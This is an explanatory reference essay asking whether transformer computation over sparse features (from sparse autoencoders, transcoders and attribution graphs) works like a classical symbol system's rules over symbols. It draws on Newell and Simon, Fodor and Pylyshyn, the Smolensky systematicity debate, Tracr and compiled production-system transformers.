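# Does transformer computation run over sparse features as a symbol system's rules run over symbols?

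## What does it mean for rules to run over symbols?

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what such a network does in terms of its internal mechanisms. They can now rewrite much of a transformer's activity as a list of "sparse features", many of which a person can recognize as concepts (the Golden Gate Bridge, Rwanda, sadness), and they can draw graphs in which some features drive others. These graphs look a good deal like the workings of a symbol system, an older kind of machine in which fixed rules turn some symbols into others. The question is whether the transformer itself resembles a symbol system or only the graphs do. To answer it, we need to know what happens between a transformer's input and its output, and what a symbol has to do in a machine for the machine's rules to run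 over it.

### Inside a transformer

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input, computes something, and adds the result back to it. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) puts its size at over 10,000 numbers per token in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

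Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones (the attention pattern), then adds in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. Very roughly, in the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", attention can bring information about the tower to the last position, and MLPs can turn information about the tower into something that favors "Paris".

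The MLP contains the units that people usually mean by "neurons". A neuron, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define it in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, is one unit in the MLP's middle layer, and its output is a single number, its activation. What it does with that number is simple. It adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Leaving constants aside, the output of the whole MLP is therefore

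a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where the activations a change with every input and the vectors w stay as training left them.

Early attempts to match each neuron to one concept, as the formula suggests, went badly because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) therefore concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The most famous example of such a neuron, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), was one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

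The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a pattern spread over many numbers, and lets the directions overlap a little. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, only 10,000 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular, since two random directions typically overlap by about 1 percent. Because of this overlap, reading one concept also picks up a trace of every other active concept. If 100 others are active at equal strength, the traces partly cancel and leave noise about a tenth the size of the signal. If 10,000 are active, the noise is as large as the signal. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time, which is what "sparse" means here. Superposition also means that each neuron takes part in many directions, so it looks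 like a jumble when studied alone.

Recent work casts doubt on how far this is true of neurons in current language models. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP. Neurons may therefore rival learned features as candidates for symbols. The graphs discussed here, though, grew out of the older view and use learned features.

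The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It works in two steps. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a far longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, nearly all of which training pushes to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the few that remain:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

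Here b is a constant and each d is a fixed direction. A sparse feature is one of these learned directions, and its activation is the number f paired with it on a given input. The largest SAE in Templeton and colleagues' *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which Chalmers takes as the main example, had 34 million features, with around 100 active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own features. The transcoder is closely related to the SAE, but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. In both cases we write "≈" because the features never add up to exactly the vector that the model had.

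### Symbols that do the work

Newell and Simon (1976) defined a physical symbol system in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. Its symbols are physical patterns that occur as parts of larger structures called expressions, and its processes create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Over time the machine produces "an evolving collection of symbol structures". Newell and Simon also explain what an expression stands for in terms of use. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.

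Newell and Simon asked for a good deal more, for example that the number of expressions be essentially unbounded, and the result is a universal computer. They also put forward the hypothesis that such systems have the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. The comparison with transformers needs neither of these. It needs only the core of the idea, and a toy machine is enough to show that. Suppose the machine has a tape with logical formulas on it, and one rule:

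1. Find an expression on the tape of the form P&Q.
2. Copy the part that stands for P.
3. Write the copy on the tape as a new expression.

Given "A&B", the machine writes "A". Given "(AvBvC)&(DvEvF)", where "v" means "or", it writes "(AvBvC)". It can do this with a formula it has never processed before, and without the information that A means "it is raining", because its rule depends only on the shape of the expression.

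The example comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, an attack on the neural networks of the 1980s as models of the mind. In a classical machine, as they define it, operations apply to representations by reference to their form. They also require a combinatorial syntax, in which complex symbols contain simpler ones and take their meaning from them, but that requirement is not at issue here. The symbols must also correspond to physical structures in the machine, and "the physical counterparts of the symbols, and their structural properties, cause the system's behavior". A machine may therefore be full of well-formed expressions and still not be classical, if its operation does not depend on how they are built. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast classical machines with mechanisms, such as energy minimization, that do not respond to how the structure of a representation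 is physically encoded.

Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, compares a classical architecture to a logician's formal system. Both have rules for building formulas and rules for transforming them. The only difference is that in a classical architecture, the process is causally sensitive to the formulas' form. A formal system in a textbook doesn't cause anything to happen, but in a machine, the presence of "A&B" on the tape has to cause the machine to write "A".

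Two things that one might expect Fodor and Pylyshyn to demand, they don't. The first is a written rule. Classical architecture, they say, carries no commitment to explicit rules behind behavior, so the tape machine can have its rule in the wiring, and a transformer could have its rules in the weights. Nobody has to find a sentence of instructions inside the model. They also don't hold it against a machine that its parts are network-like. A network of simple units can implement a classical machine, just as transistors do, so the fact that a transformer consists of multiplications and additions settles nothing either way. What counts is how the states that represent things act on one another. (Whether a component of a vector can do the causal work that a mark on a tape does is a separate philosophical dispute, and Aydede's subject.)

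### Readable and operative

A value can be decodable from a system without affecting it. Someone who knows a room well could work out the reading of a thermometer on its wall without looking at it, from the softness of the butter and the feel of the air. But nothing in the room depends on that reading, and the butter would stay just as soft if the thermometer were removed. If the thermometer were connected to the boiler, its reading would be no easier to decode, but changing it would change the room's temperature.

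A state is readable if an observer can recover it from the system, and operative if what the system does next depends on it. Symbols in a classical machine are operative, but sparse features are, to begin with, only readable. Researchers recover them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) attached from outside, and the model runs the same way with or without it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn drew a related distinction about diagrams of networks, in which the labels on the nodes play no part in how the network operates. If a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A", the diagram looks like an inference, but the network would go through the same transitions under any other labels. By contrast, changing the symbols on the tape changes the machine's behavior, and even replacing an expression with a synonym can alter the computation.

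A feature's name, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", causes nothing in the model, and no one supposes that it does, so this is not a direct objection to interpretability. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's diagram, the first node excites the second whatever the nodes are called. It is an open question whether a feature's activation is like that excitation, a state that later computation uses, or like the reading of the unconnected thermometer.

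Chalmers's paper illustrates how far one can get with readability alone. It is about propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or having the goal of winning a game of chess. The central challenge is "thought logging", building a system that keeps a running record of all of a model's most relevant attitudes. As a step toward it, Chalmers proposes feature logging, which means running an SAE on Claude's residual stream at every token while the model answers questions as usual, and recording which features are active.

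Such a log would be valuable, and Chalmers is frank about its limits:

- The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge can respond to other bridges.
- The "sycophancy" feature is active when the model is being sycophantic, which doesn't require the model to have a concept of sycophancy.
- A list of concepts leaves out how they combine. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

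A log is only meant to record what is active, not what acts on what, which further limits its use in the comparison with symbol systems. Two models could produce the same log even if in one each feature caused the next and in the other all the features were by-products of some process that no feature captured. Chalmers notes that propositional interpretability doesn't require a "language of thought", Fodor's name for a classical system in the head. But he does suggest adding links to the log from earlier attitudes to later ones they played a substantial role in forming, along with notes on the mechanisms responsible. Such links would be claims about operations. An attribution graph is an attempt at something similar for features. It links the features active on one prompt by how much each contributes to later ones.

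Chalmers sorts theories of what an internal state represents by whether they appeal to information (what the state correlates with) or to use (what the state goes on to bring about). Researchers can often train a classifier, known as a probe, to recover some fact from a network's activations without showing that the network uses that fact. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found evidence of use in a network they had trained on the board game Othello. From its activations they could decode whether there was a black tile on the square e4. When they altered the activations to encode a white tile there, the network made moves that were more appropriate to a white tile. There is some evidence of use for the Golden Gate Bridge feature too, since Claude talks obsessively about the bridge when researchers amplify it. This shows that the direction can drive the output when amplified, but it is weaker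 evidence about what the feature does at the strength it has on an ordinary prompt.

### Four tests

The four tests below are this reference's own working analysis. They restate what Newell, Simon, Fodor and Pylyshyn require of symbols so that experiments could provide evidence about whether a transformer meets those requirements. None of those writers had learned features in mind or left a checklist for deciding whether a network's features are its symbols. The requirements could also be divided up differently.

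The first test is whether features cause what follows, just as Fodor and Pylyshyn require the counterparts of symbols to produce the system's behavior. A natural way to test this is to change one feature's activation inside the running model, leave the rest of the model's state at that point alone, and measure what happens to later features and to the output. If nothing changes, the feature registered information without affecting the computation.

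Causes can be real and still be a small part of the story, which is why there has to be a test of closure. The next features must follow from the present ones, with nothing needed from beneath them. Write s for the complete list of features active so far in a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). The computation is closed over features if the next ones are given by

next features = F(s)

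and it is not closed if the best anyone can write is

next features = F(s, u)

where u is something in the activations that no feature expresses. The tape machine is closed. Anyone who knows the rule and what is on the tape can say what the machine will write, and need not ask what the tape is made of.

The idea behind this test comes from *The Knowledge Level*, Newell's 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Newell described computers as having levels, from physical devices through circuits and logic up to the symbol level, where programs live. Specifying a system at one level completely determines its behavior at that level, given the starting and boundary conditions, which is why programmers need to know so little about circuits. Newell also insisted that a level is more than a convenient description, since only some circuits are built so that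 they can be described as systems of logic gates. By contrast, researchers can train an SAE on any large collection of vectors and get some dictionary, so having one does not yet show that the model has a level of features in Newell's sense.

Real computers don't pass the test of closure perfectly either. As Newell said, levels are approximations, and errors at a lower level can produce behavior that the higher level cannot explain. If a stray charge flips a bit in memory, a program that should print 4 might print 5, and nothing in the program would explain why, but the computer was still running the program. Closure therefore comes in degrees, and a transformer shouldn't fail the test for a lapse we would accept in an ordinary computer. We need to know how often the feature-level account has to be supplemented with lower-level details, how much difference those details make, and what kind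 of details they are. Features would still be a good approximation if they left out only small random disturbances, but if they leave out information that later layers use, the rules over features miss some of the computation. There is no agreed threshold at which a description stops counting as a level.

A third test is generality, which requires a feature to follow the same rule wherever it occurs. The rule on the tape counts as a rule mostly because it applies to any expression of the form P&Q. A huge table of which features follow which on each prompt could be causally correct and complete for those prompts, but it would not help with a new one. A rule can depend on context as long as the context is itself stated in features. "A excites C unless B is active" is therefore a rule, but "A excites C on this prompt and suppresses it on that one" is not if no feature accounts for the difference.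 Chalmers reports a possible example of failure from outside the work on features. Researchers can edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even advises people to fly to Rome to see it, but the edited model does not then complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". This means that the edit did not change a general symbol for a fact about the tower.

The final test is faithfulness, which requires the mechanism we describe to be the one the model uses. Two calculators can agree on every product even if one multiplies by repeated addition and the other looks up answers in a table. A correct account of the first would be false of the second, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the error. This risk is acute for transcoders because a transcoder is a separate network, trained to match the outputs of the MLP it replaces, and it can compute those outputs differently.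 A network made of transcoders could therefore have features that cause one another by closed and general rules even if the transformer doesn't. To find out whether the transformer does, researchers have to intervene on it or work with a model whose mechanism is known in advance.

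## Can rules run over the parts of a vector at all?

If an argument from 1990 is right, the four tests are pointless. Its conclusion is that the components of a sum cannot cause anything. A sparse feature is one component of a vector, which is the sum of many such components. No rule would then run over features in any transformer, and no experiment could show otherwise.

The argument comes from the dispute that followed Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on neural networks. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Philosophers call this systematicity, and it is easy to explain if the mind is a classical machine, which builds both thoughts from the same symbols. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that a neural network could do something similar. It would represent the thought that John loves the girl as the sum of two vectors, one for John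 in the role of the lover and one for the girl in the role of the person loved.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin presented Smolensky with a dilemma. If networks can't account for systematicity, they are no basis for a theory of the mind. If they can, but only because their processes respond to the constituents of their representations, they are at best a way of implementing a classical machine. Smolensky wanted to avoid both outcomes, but if the second holds for transformers, the answer to this report's question is yes.

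### Why a sum might have no working parts

Fodor and McLaughlin didn't think that Smolensky's vectors got even that far. Take a network with two units, and let the pattern (3, 1) stand for John as the lover and (1, 2) for the girl as the person loved. Adding them gives (4, 3). The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. One symbol is a classical constituent of another only if it is physically present whenever the other is. Nobody can write "A&B" without writing "A".
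2. Only what is physically present can cause what happens next.
3. When the network represents John and the girl together, its units stand at 4 and 3. The patterns (3, 1) and (1, 2) are nowhere in it.
4. So those two patterns do not cause what the network does next. The activities 4 and 3 do.
5. Classical rules need constituents that are causes, so no classical rule runs over the parts of the sum.

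*Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* (Hadley, 1996) quotes Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that "Classical constituents can't be just imaginary". The objection that a vector's parts are imaginary has some force, because a sum does not determine its parts. The vector (4, 3), for example, equals (2, 0) + (2, 3), but it can be split in infinitely many other ways. There is no such ambiguity about an "A" written on a tape. The residual stream is also a running sum, and a sparse autoencoder's features are one way of splitting it.

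*Bee-ing There* (Tetzlaff, 2006), a dissertation on whether honeybees have a language of thought, contrasts how a classical system and a network would go from "if there's smoke, there's fire" to "if there's no fire, there's no smoke". In a classical system, the mechanism responsible is sensitive to the symbols inside the first sentence. In a network, the first thought might be the pattern (1, 2, 3, 4) and the second (5, 6, 7, 8). The activity of each unit and the strengths of the connections together produce the second pattern, so the explanation doesn't refer to smoke or fire. Tetzlaff sides with the classical view.

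### Reading one part of a sum

In reply, Smolensky granted that unit activities cause the network's behavior, but held that the constituents still explain what it does. People say much the same about ordinary computers. Voltages cause a processor's output, and "the program copied A" still explains it. Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that each symbol in the computer has its own physical counterpart, whereas (3, 1) has no separate counterpart for each constituent. The disagreement then depends on what it takes to have a counterpart.

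A little arithmetic helps here. Add a third unit to the network, which multiplies the first unit's activity by 0.4 and the second's by −0.2, and sums the results:

- John alone, (3, 1): 1.2 − 0.2 = 1
- the girl alone, (1, 2): 0.4 − 0.4 = 0
- both, (4, 3): 1.6 − 0.6 = 1

The new unit responds to John's pattern but not to the girl's, even though the two patterns overlap on every unit. If John's pattern is doubled in the sum, the vector becomes (7, 4) and the response doubles to 2. Changing the strength of the girl's pattern doesn't change the response.

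This undermines step 2, the idea that a part must be separately present to make a difference. It doesn't refute step 3, since (3, 1) is still not written anywhere. It also makes the choice of how to split the sum somewhat less arbitrary. Nothing in (4, 3) itself favors one split over another, but the weights that read it can. A network with one unit that responds only to (3, 1) and another that responds only to (1, 2) treats those patterns as parts, but not (2, 0) and (2, 3). Someone could still insist that the "real" cause is (4, 3), but that disagreement is mostly about the word "cause", since the causal test measures only what happens when an experimenter changes the part.

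This reply depends on two conditions. First, the network has to contain such readers, which has to be checked in its weights and can't be determined from the sum. Second, the method works perfectly only if the patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Under superposition, the patterns can't all be linearly independent, so sparse features could at best be approximate parts.

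Hadley defends the constituents by looking at what happens before they are summed. They causally determine the mathematical properties of the combined vector, and those properties then produce systematic behavior. In the example, if the network had not added John's pattern, its units would stand at 1 and 2 instead of 4 and 3, and everything downstream would differ. Hadley also points out that classical constituents have no causal powers by themselves. A formula on a tape does nothing until an algorithm operates on it. If we count the algorithm when we say that a classical constituent has effects, it is only fair to count the network's weights too.

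The philosopher Eric Lormand reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same vectors. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand (1991) takes "parts" as literally as one would for the words in a sentence, and still argues that Smolensky's representations have syntactic parts. On this view, they are an example of a language of thought rather than an alternative to one. Some philosophers deny that the vectors have parts that can act. Others think they do, but disagree about whether this makes the vectors classical, as Lormand holds, or not classical in the old way. The dispute was never resolved. According to *On being systematically connectionist*, a connectionist reply, no major supporter of the classical view was known to have conceded in print. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, was still arguing that Smolensky's solution failed.

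### Structure without symbols

Not everyone on the network side wanted the parts to be causes. David Chalmers set out to show that a network could respond to the structure of a sentence without ever taking the sentence apart. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, describes the experiment, which dates from 1990. It used sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive forms, with five possible words in each slot, which makes 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. The experiment had three stages:

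1. One network learned to squeeze each sentence into a pattern over 13 units and to recover the sentence from it.
2. A second network learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive, from 75 pairs.
3. Chalmers gave the second network the 50 active sentences left over and decoded the results.

All 50 came out as the correct passive. The reverse transformation, from passive to active, worked equally well.

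According to Chalmers, this is a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin, because the patterns contain no separate tokens of "John" or "Michael" and the network still handles their structure. He also argues that the network does more than implement a classical machine, because its process is "direct and holistic", whereas a classical one would first have to extract the names and then rearrange them.

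The test was fairly easy, though. The first network had already learned all 250 sentences, including those in the test, so the second network faced only new combinations of familiar words. The second network may also have done some extraction. It had a layer of 13 hidden units, and its score doesn't rule out that some of them picked out the subject or the object, much as the third unit in the arithmetic example picks out John.

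If Chalmers is right about the mechanism, his result shows that a network can be perfectly systematic, at least on a small task, without any rules running over symbols. A transformer's skill at grammar or logic would then be only weak evidence that it uses such rules.

A later experiment on a trained network is evidence against the claim that parts of a sum are idle. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, recount work by Soulos and colleagues from 2020 on a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. The network had learned to follow commands such as "jump twice after run left". Nobody had designed it to have parts, but Soulos and colleagues found that they could approximate the vector that encoded a command as a sum of parts, one for each word in its role. When they subtracted the part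 for "twice" and added the corresponding part for "thrice", the output changed to the correct one for "jump thrice after run left". By making several such swaps in a row, they could get the output for "walk thrice after look right".

Some networks may have no parts to swap. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked whether networks contain anything like beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them. We think of beliefs as discrete, with interpretable content and their own causal roles, so we can say that someone acted on one belief and not another. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether each of 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", was true. It learned them all, but it stored them together in the same weights, and no part of it held one proposition without the others. It therefore made no sense to ask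 which stored belief had produced an answer.

That case concerns what a network stores in its weights, while sparse features describe what is active on a given input, so it isn't direct evidence against features. But features would need something close to the same three properties to serve as symbols, and a sparse autoencoder does not by itself show that they have the third.

### Transformers built to run programs

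*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) offers a working counterexample to the argument that rules cannot run over the parts of a vector. It presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions match what the two parts of a transformer layer can do. Instructions that apply a function at every position separately become MLPs, and instructions that gather information from selected positions become attention heads. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own set of dimensions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable.

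One of the programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled transformer has a residual stream of 14 numbers per token, and 12 of them hold the input. An MLP sets one of the other two to 1 if the token is "x" and to 0 if it isn't. An attention head then averages that number over the positions so far and writes the result into the remaining number. For the input "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

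Fodor and McLaughlin would have little to object to here, since each variable has its own numbers. Trained networks don't separate variables as cleanly, so Lindner and colleagues also compressed their models. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions whenever a layer writes to it and expands it whenever a layer reads from it. The compressed models dropped unnecessary variables and put less important ones into superposition. Researchers have since tried to make compiled models more realistic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 collection of 86 programs with compiled transformers. The collection's makers trained each compressed model so that interventions on it have the same effects as interventions on the uncompressed one.

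In 2024, Smolensky and colleagues built something more ambitious, a transformer that runs a production system, which is one of the classic designs of symbolic AI. A production system is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. When the symbols in a workspace meet a rule's condition, that rule's action changes them.

Their main example is a pattern-copying task. The prompt shows "BC V DE" turning into "DE V BC", then gives "FG V JKL", and the machine has to write "JKL V FG". The letters are arbitrary. The machine first parses the prompt, labeling each symbol with the part of the prompt it belongs to, the slot of the pattern it fills, and whether it comes first in that slot. It then writes the answer one symbol at a time.

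### One rule, from program to vector

Suppose the machine has just written J, so that K should come next. The rule responsible is called ContField. Without its bookkeeping, it amounts to this:

- **Condition:** find a position where (a) the preceding symbol is the same as the one just written, (b) that preceding symbol is in the new question, and (c) the position's own symbol is not the first in its slot.
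- **Action:** copy the symbol at that position into the current one.

Attention implements the condition. At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. In an ordinary transformer, the better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the other position's value the head adds in. In this machine, the vectors consist of blocks, one for each variable. Each block has a single 1, whose place gives the variable's value, and 0s everywhere else. The query at the current position has a 1 for J in the block for the preceding symbol, a 1 for "new question" in the block for the part of the prompt, and a 1 for "not first" in the third block.

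Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding up the products (the dot product) then simply counts the conditions that hold. Dividing by three gives a score that reaches 1 only if all of them do:

| Position | (a) Follows J | (b) Follows a symbol in the new question | (c) Not first in slot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C in the example question | no | no | yes | 1/3 |
| J in the new question | no | yes | no | 1/3 |
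| K in the new question | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| L in the new question | no | yes | yes | 2/3 |

The machine attends only to a position with a perfect score, here the one that holds K. The value at that position has a 1 for K in the symbol block. The machine doubles it and adds it to the current state, which still has a 1 for J. Writing only the places for J, K and L, the symbol block goes through

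(1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 0) → (0, 1, 0)

where the last step keeps the largest number in the block, sets it to 1 and clears the rest. J has become K. At the next position the same rule turns K into L. After that its condition fails, because nothing follows L in the same slot, and other rules start the next slot.

To build the query, the weights behind this rule copy whatever is in the symbol block into the block for the preceding symbol, using an identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. They contain no reference to J or K, so the rule applies to any symbol the machine can represent. The machine got every prompt right when Smolensky and colleagues ran it on 1,000 prompts from each of four test sets, including one with unfamiliar symbols, one with slots of seven symbols and one with seven slots.

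So far, each variable has had its own block. Smolensky and colleagues also prove that the rules don't need the blocks. One can rotate the whole space so that every number in the vector carries part of every variable. A rotation leaves all dot products unchanged, so a query still matches the same key perfectly and falls short of the others by the same amount. The action changes slightly, because the machine now has to subtract the vector for the old value and add the vector for the new one. The machine still follows the same program, symbol for symbol, even though every variable is now as "imaginary" as the patterns in the (4, 3) example.

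I think this is the most direct answer to Fodor and McLaughlin. The rotated variables overlap on the same units, but their directions are still perpendicular, so reading one picks up nothing from the rest. However, the proof doesn't cover superposition, where the directions are not all perpendicular and reading one variable can pick up some of the others.

### What training finds

The production-system transformer is unusual in other ways too. It has no MLPs, the components that transcoders replace. Each layer has one attention head and one rule, for 29 rules in all, and the model can repeat some of its layers until nothing changes. One rule requires attending to later text, which ordinary language models can't do. When the model moves to the next position, it passes on its entire final state, whereas a language model passes on only the token it has generated. Tracr's models are closer to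 standard ones and do have MLPs, but an MLP that turns one symbol into another in these models is just a lookup table.

Smolensky and colleagues show that, with these liberties, the design's programming language can express any computable function. But this result is about what some setting of the weights can do, and they stress that their work is about "computability, and not learnability". Lindner and colleagues likewise say only that their compiled weights "could, in principle, be learned".

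Fodor and McLaughlin had made a related complaint about Smolensky's networks. They conceded that one could wire a network so that it can represent "John loves the girl" only if it can also represent "the girl loves John", but one could equally well wire it so that the ability to represent the first comes with the ability to represent something unrelated. Chalmers replied that the brain would not be systematic either if it were wired differently. That seems a fair answer to an objection about the mind. But the complaint is a useful warning about transformers, because their architecture allows weights that run rules over symbols and also weights that don't. Training determines which weights a network ends up with, and it rewards correct predictions however the network arrives at them.

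Smolensky and colleagues trained three small transformers from scratch on the pattern-copying task and got quite different results from those of the compiled machine. On ordinary held-out prompts, two of the three got over 99.8 percent right and the third about 86 percent. All three scored below 1 percent on prompts with unfamiliar symbols, 63 to 71 percent on prompts with slots of seven symbols, and 18 to 33 percent on prompts with seven slots. Smolensky and colleagues conclude that what the models had learned was tied to particular symbols. But training had shown the models the unfamiliar symbols only in prompts that asked them to repeat a single one, so some of the errors may have occurred because the models never learned to represent those symbols properly. Even so, a model with ContField in its weights would not fail this way once it could represent the symbols.

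Training can produce rule-like weights when researchers constrain the model to favor them. Friedman and colleagues (2023) restricted a transformer so that each variable had its own dimensions and each head attended to a single position. After training, they could translate its weights into a readable program. This worked for simpler tasks, but the model had trouble with long inputs and with finding compact programs.

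Ordinary language models have no such restrictions, but they already show hints of symbolic machinery, including in some of their attention heads. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied a trained language model on prompts that say where two people live and then ask about one of them. The model had learned to give each fact what was in effect an identifier, which it added to the vectors for both the person and the place, in a part of the residual stream set aside for such identifiers. Smolensky and colleagues note that these identifiers correspond directly to the labels their machine uses to mark the parts of a prompt.

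## How does an attribution graph turn a forward pass into steps between features?

Nobody wrote down rules for an ordinary language model, so to find out whether it has any that run over features, researchers first need to see how its features act on one another. Their main tool for this is the attribution graph, which they draw for one prompt at a time. To draw it, they build a second model that gives the same result on that prompt using more convenient parts, and graph that model instead of the original.

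### Why sparse autoencoders give no steps

Suppose we train one SAE on an MLP's inputs and another on its outputs. On some prompt, the first finds an active feature for Polish surnames, and the second finds an active feature we want to explain. Removing the Polish-surname feature switches the later one off. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) use this example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to show how little we would learn from such an experiment. A feature for English surnames might switch the later feature on just as well, and on other prompts the Polish-surname feature might be active without the later one.

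The difficulty is the MLP in between. An SAE feature is usually a combination of a great many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature depends on what else is active. A single neuron is enough to show this. Suppose it receives two features with activations p and q, and outputs

max(0, p + q − 1)

Raising p from 0 to 1 increases this neuron's output by 1 when q is 1, but has no effect when q is 0. No single number can therefore describe how strongly p drives the neuron, and a real MLP has thousands of neurons. Researchers can still measure the link on one prompt, but the measurement may not hold on the next, so it is poor evidence for a general rule.

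### Transcoders

A transcoder gets around the MLP by replacing it. Others had proposed the idea without exploring it before Dunefsky and colleagues turned it into a method. Their transcoder is itself an MLP, but a much wider one with few units active at a time. Given the MLP's input x, it computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

output = Dz + c

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, E and D are matrices, and b and c are constants. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature has an encoder vector (a row of E), which determines how strongly it responds to x, and a decoder vector (a column of D), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. An SAE has the same two parts. Only the target differs, and since a transcoder's target is the MLP's output, training minimizes

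‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in the prediction. The second is the sum of the activations, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

With a transcoder in place of the MLP, the nonlinear part of the computation sits inside each feature, and between features there is only addition. An early feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream. A later feature takes the dot product of its encoder vector with whatever the stream contains. At the same token position, the contribution of feature i to the input of a later feature j is therefore

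zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of i and eⱼ the encoder vector of j. The activation zᵢ changes from prompt to prompt, but the dot product stays the same. It is called the virtual weight between the two features, and anyone who has the weights can calculate it without running the model.

Dunefsky and colleagues used the same method to find what a feature responds to. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, they calculated which vocabulary tokens would activate it most. The top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

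Transcoder features seem about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues blindly compared 50 of each from one layer of a small model and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Transcoders' accuracy is less clear. Dunefsky and colleagues found them at least as accurate as SAEs, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the makers of a large public collection of SAEs found transcoders worse at all six layers they compared. Differences in tuning may explain the disagreement.

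The survey also makes the more basic point that a virtual weight belongs to the transcoder and describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP. Nobody has bounded how much errors in that approximation distort the contributions.

### Features that write to many layers

With one transcoder per layer, the same feature often appears in several layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information has to be amplified repeatedly to keep having an effect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), whose method most later work follows, describes a graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" that contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row.

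Their solution is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. Write xₗ for the residual stream at layer l and yₗ for the output of that layer's MLP. The activations of the features at layer l, and the CLT's prediction of the MLP's output, are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

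JumpReLU sets a number to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it alone. The matrix Dₖₗ holds the decoder vectors with which features at layer k write to layer l. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢₗ‖ · aᵢₗ)

Here aᵢₗ is the activation of feature i at layer l, dᵢₗ is the concatenation of all its decoder vectors, and researchers choose the constants λ and c. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so strengthening an already strongly active feature barely increases the penalty. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their activations. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the activations and growing the decoder vectors to compensate.

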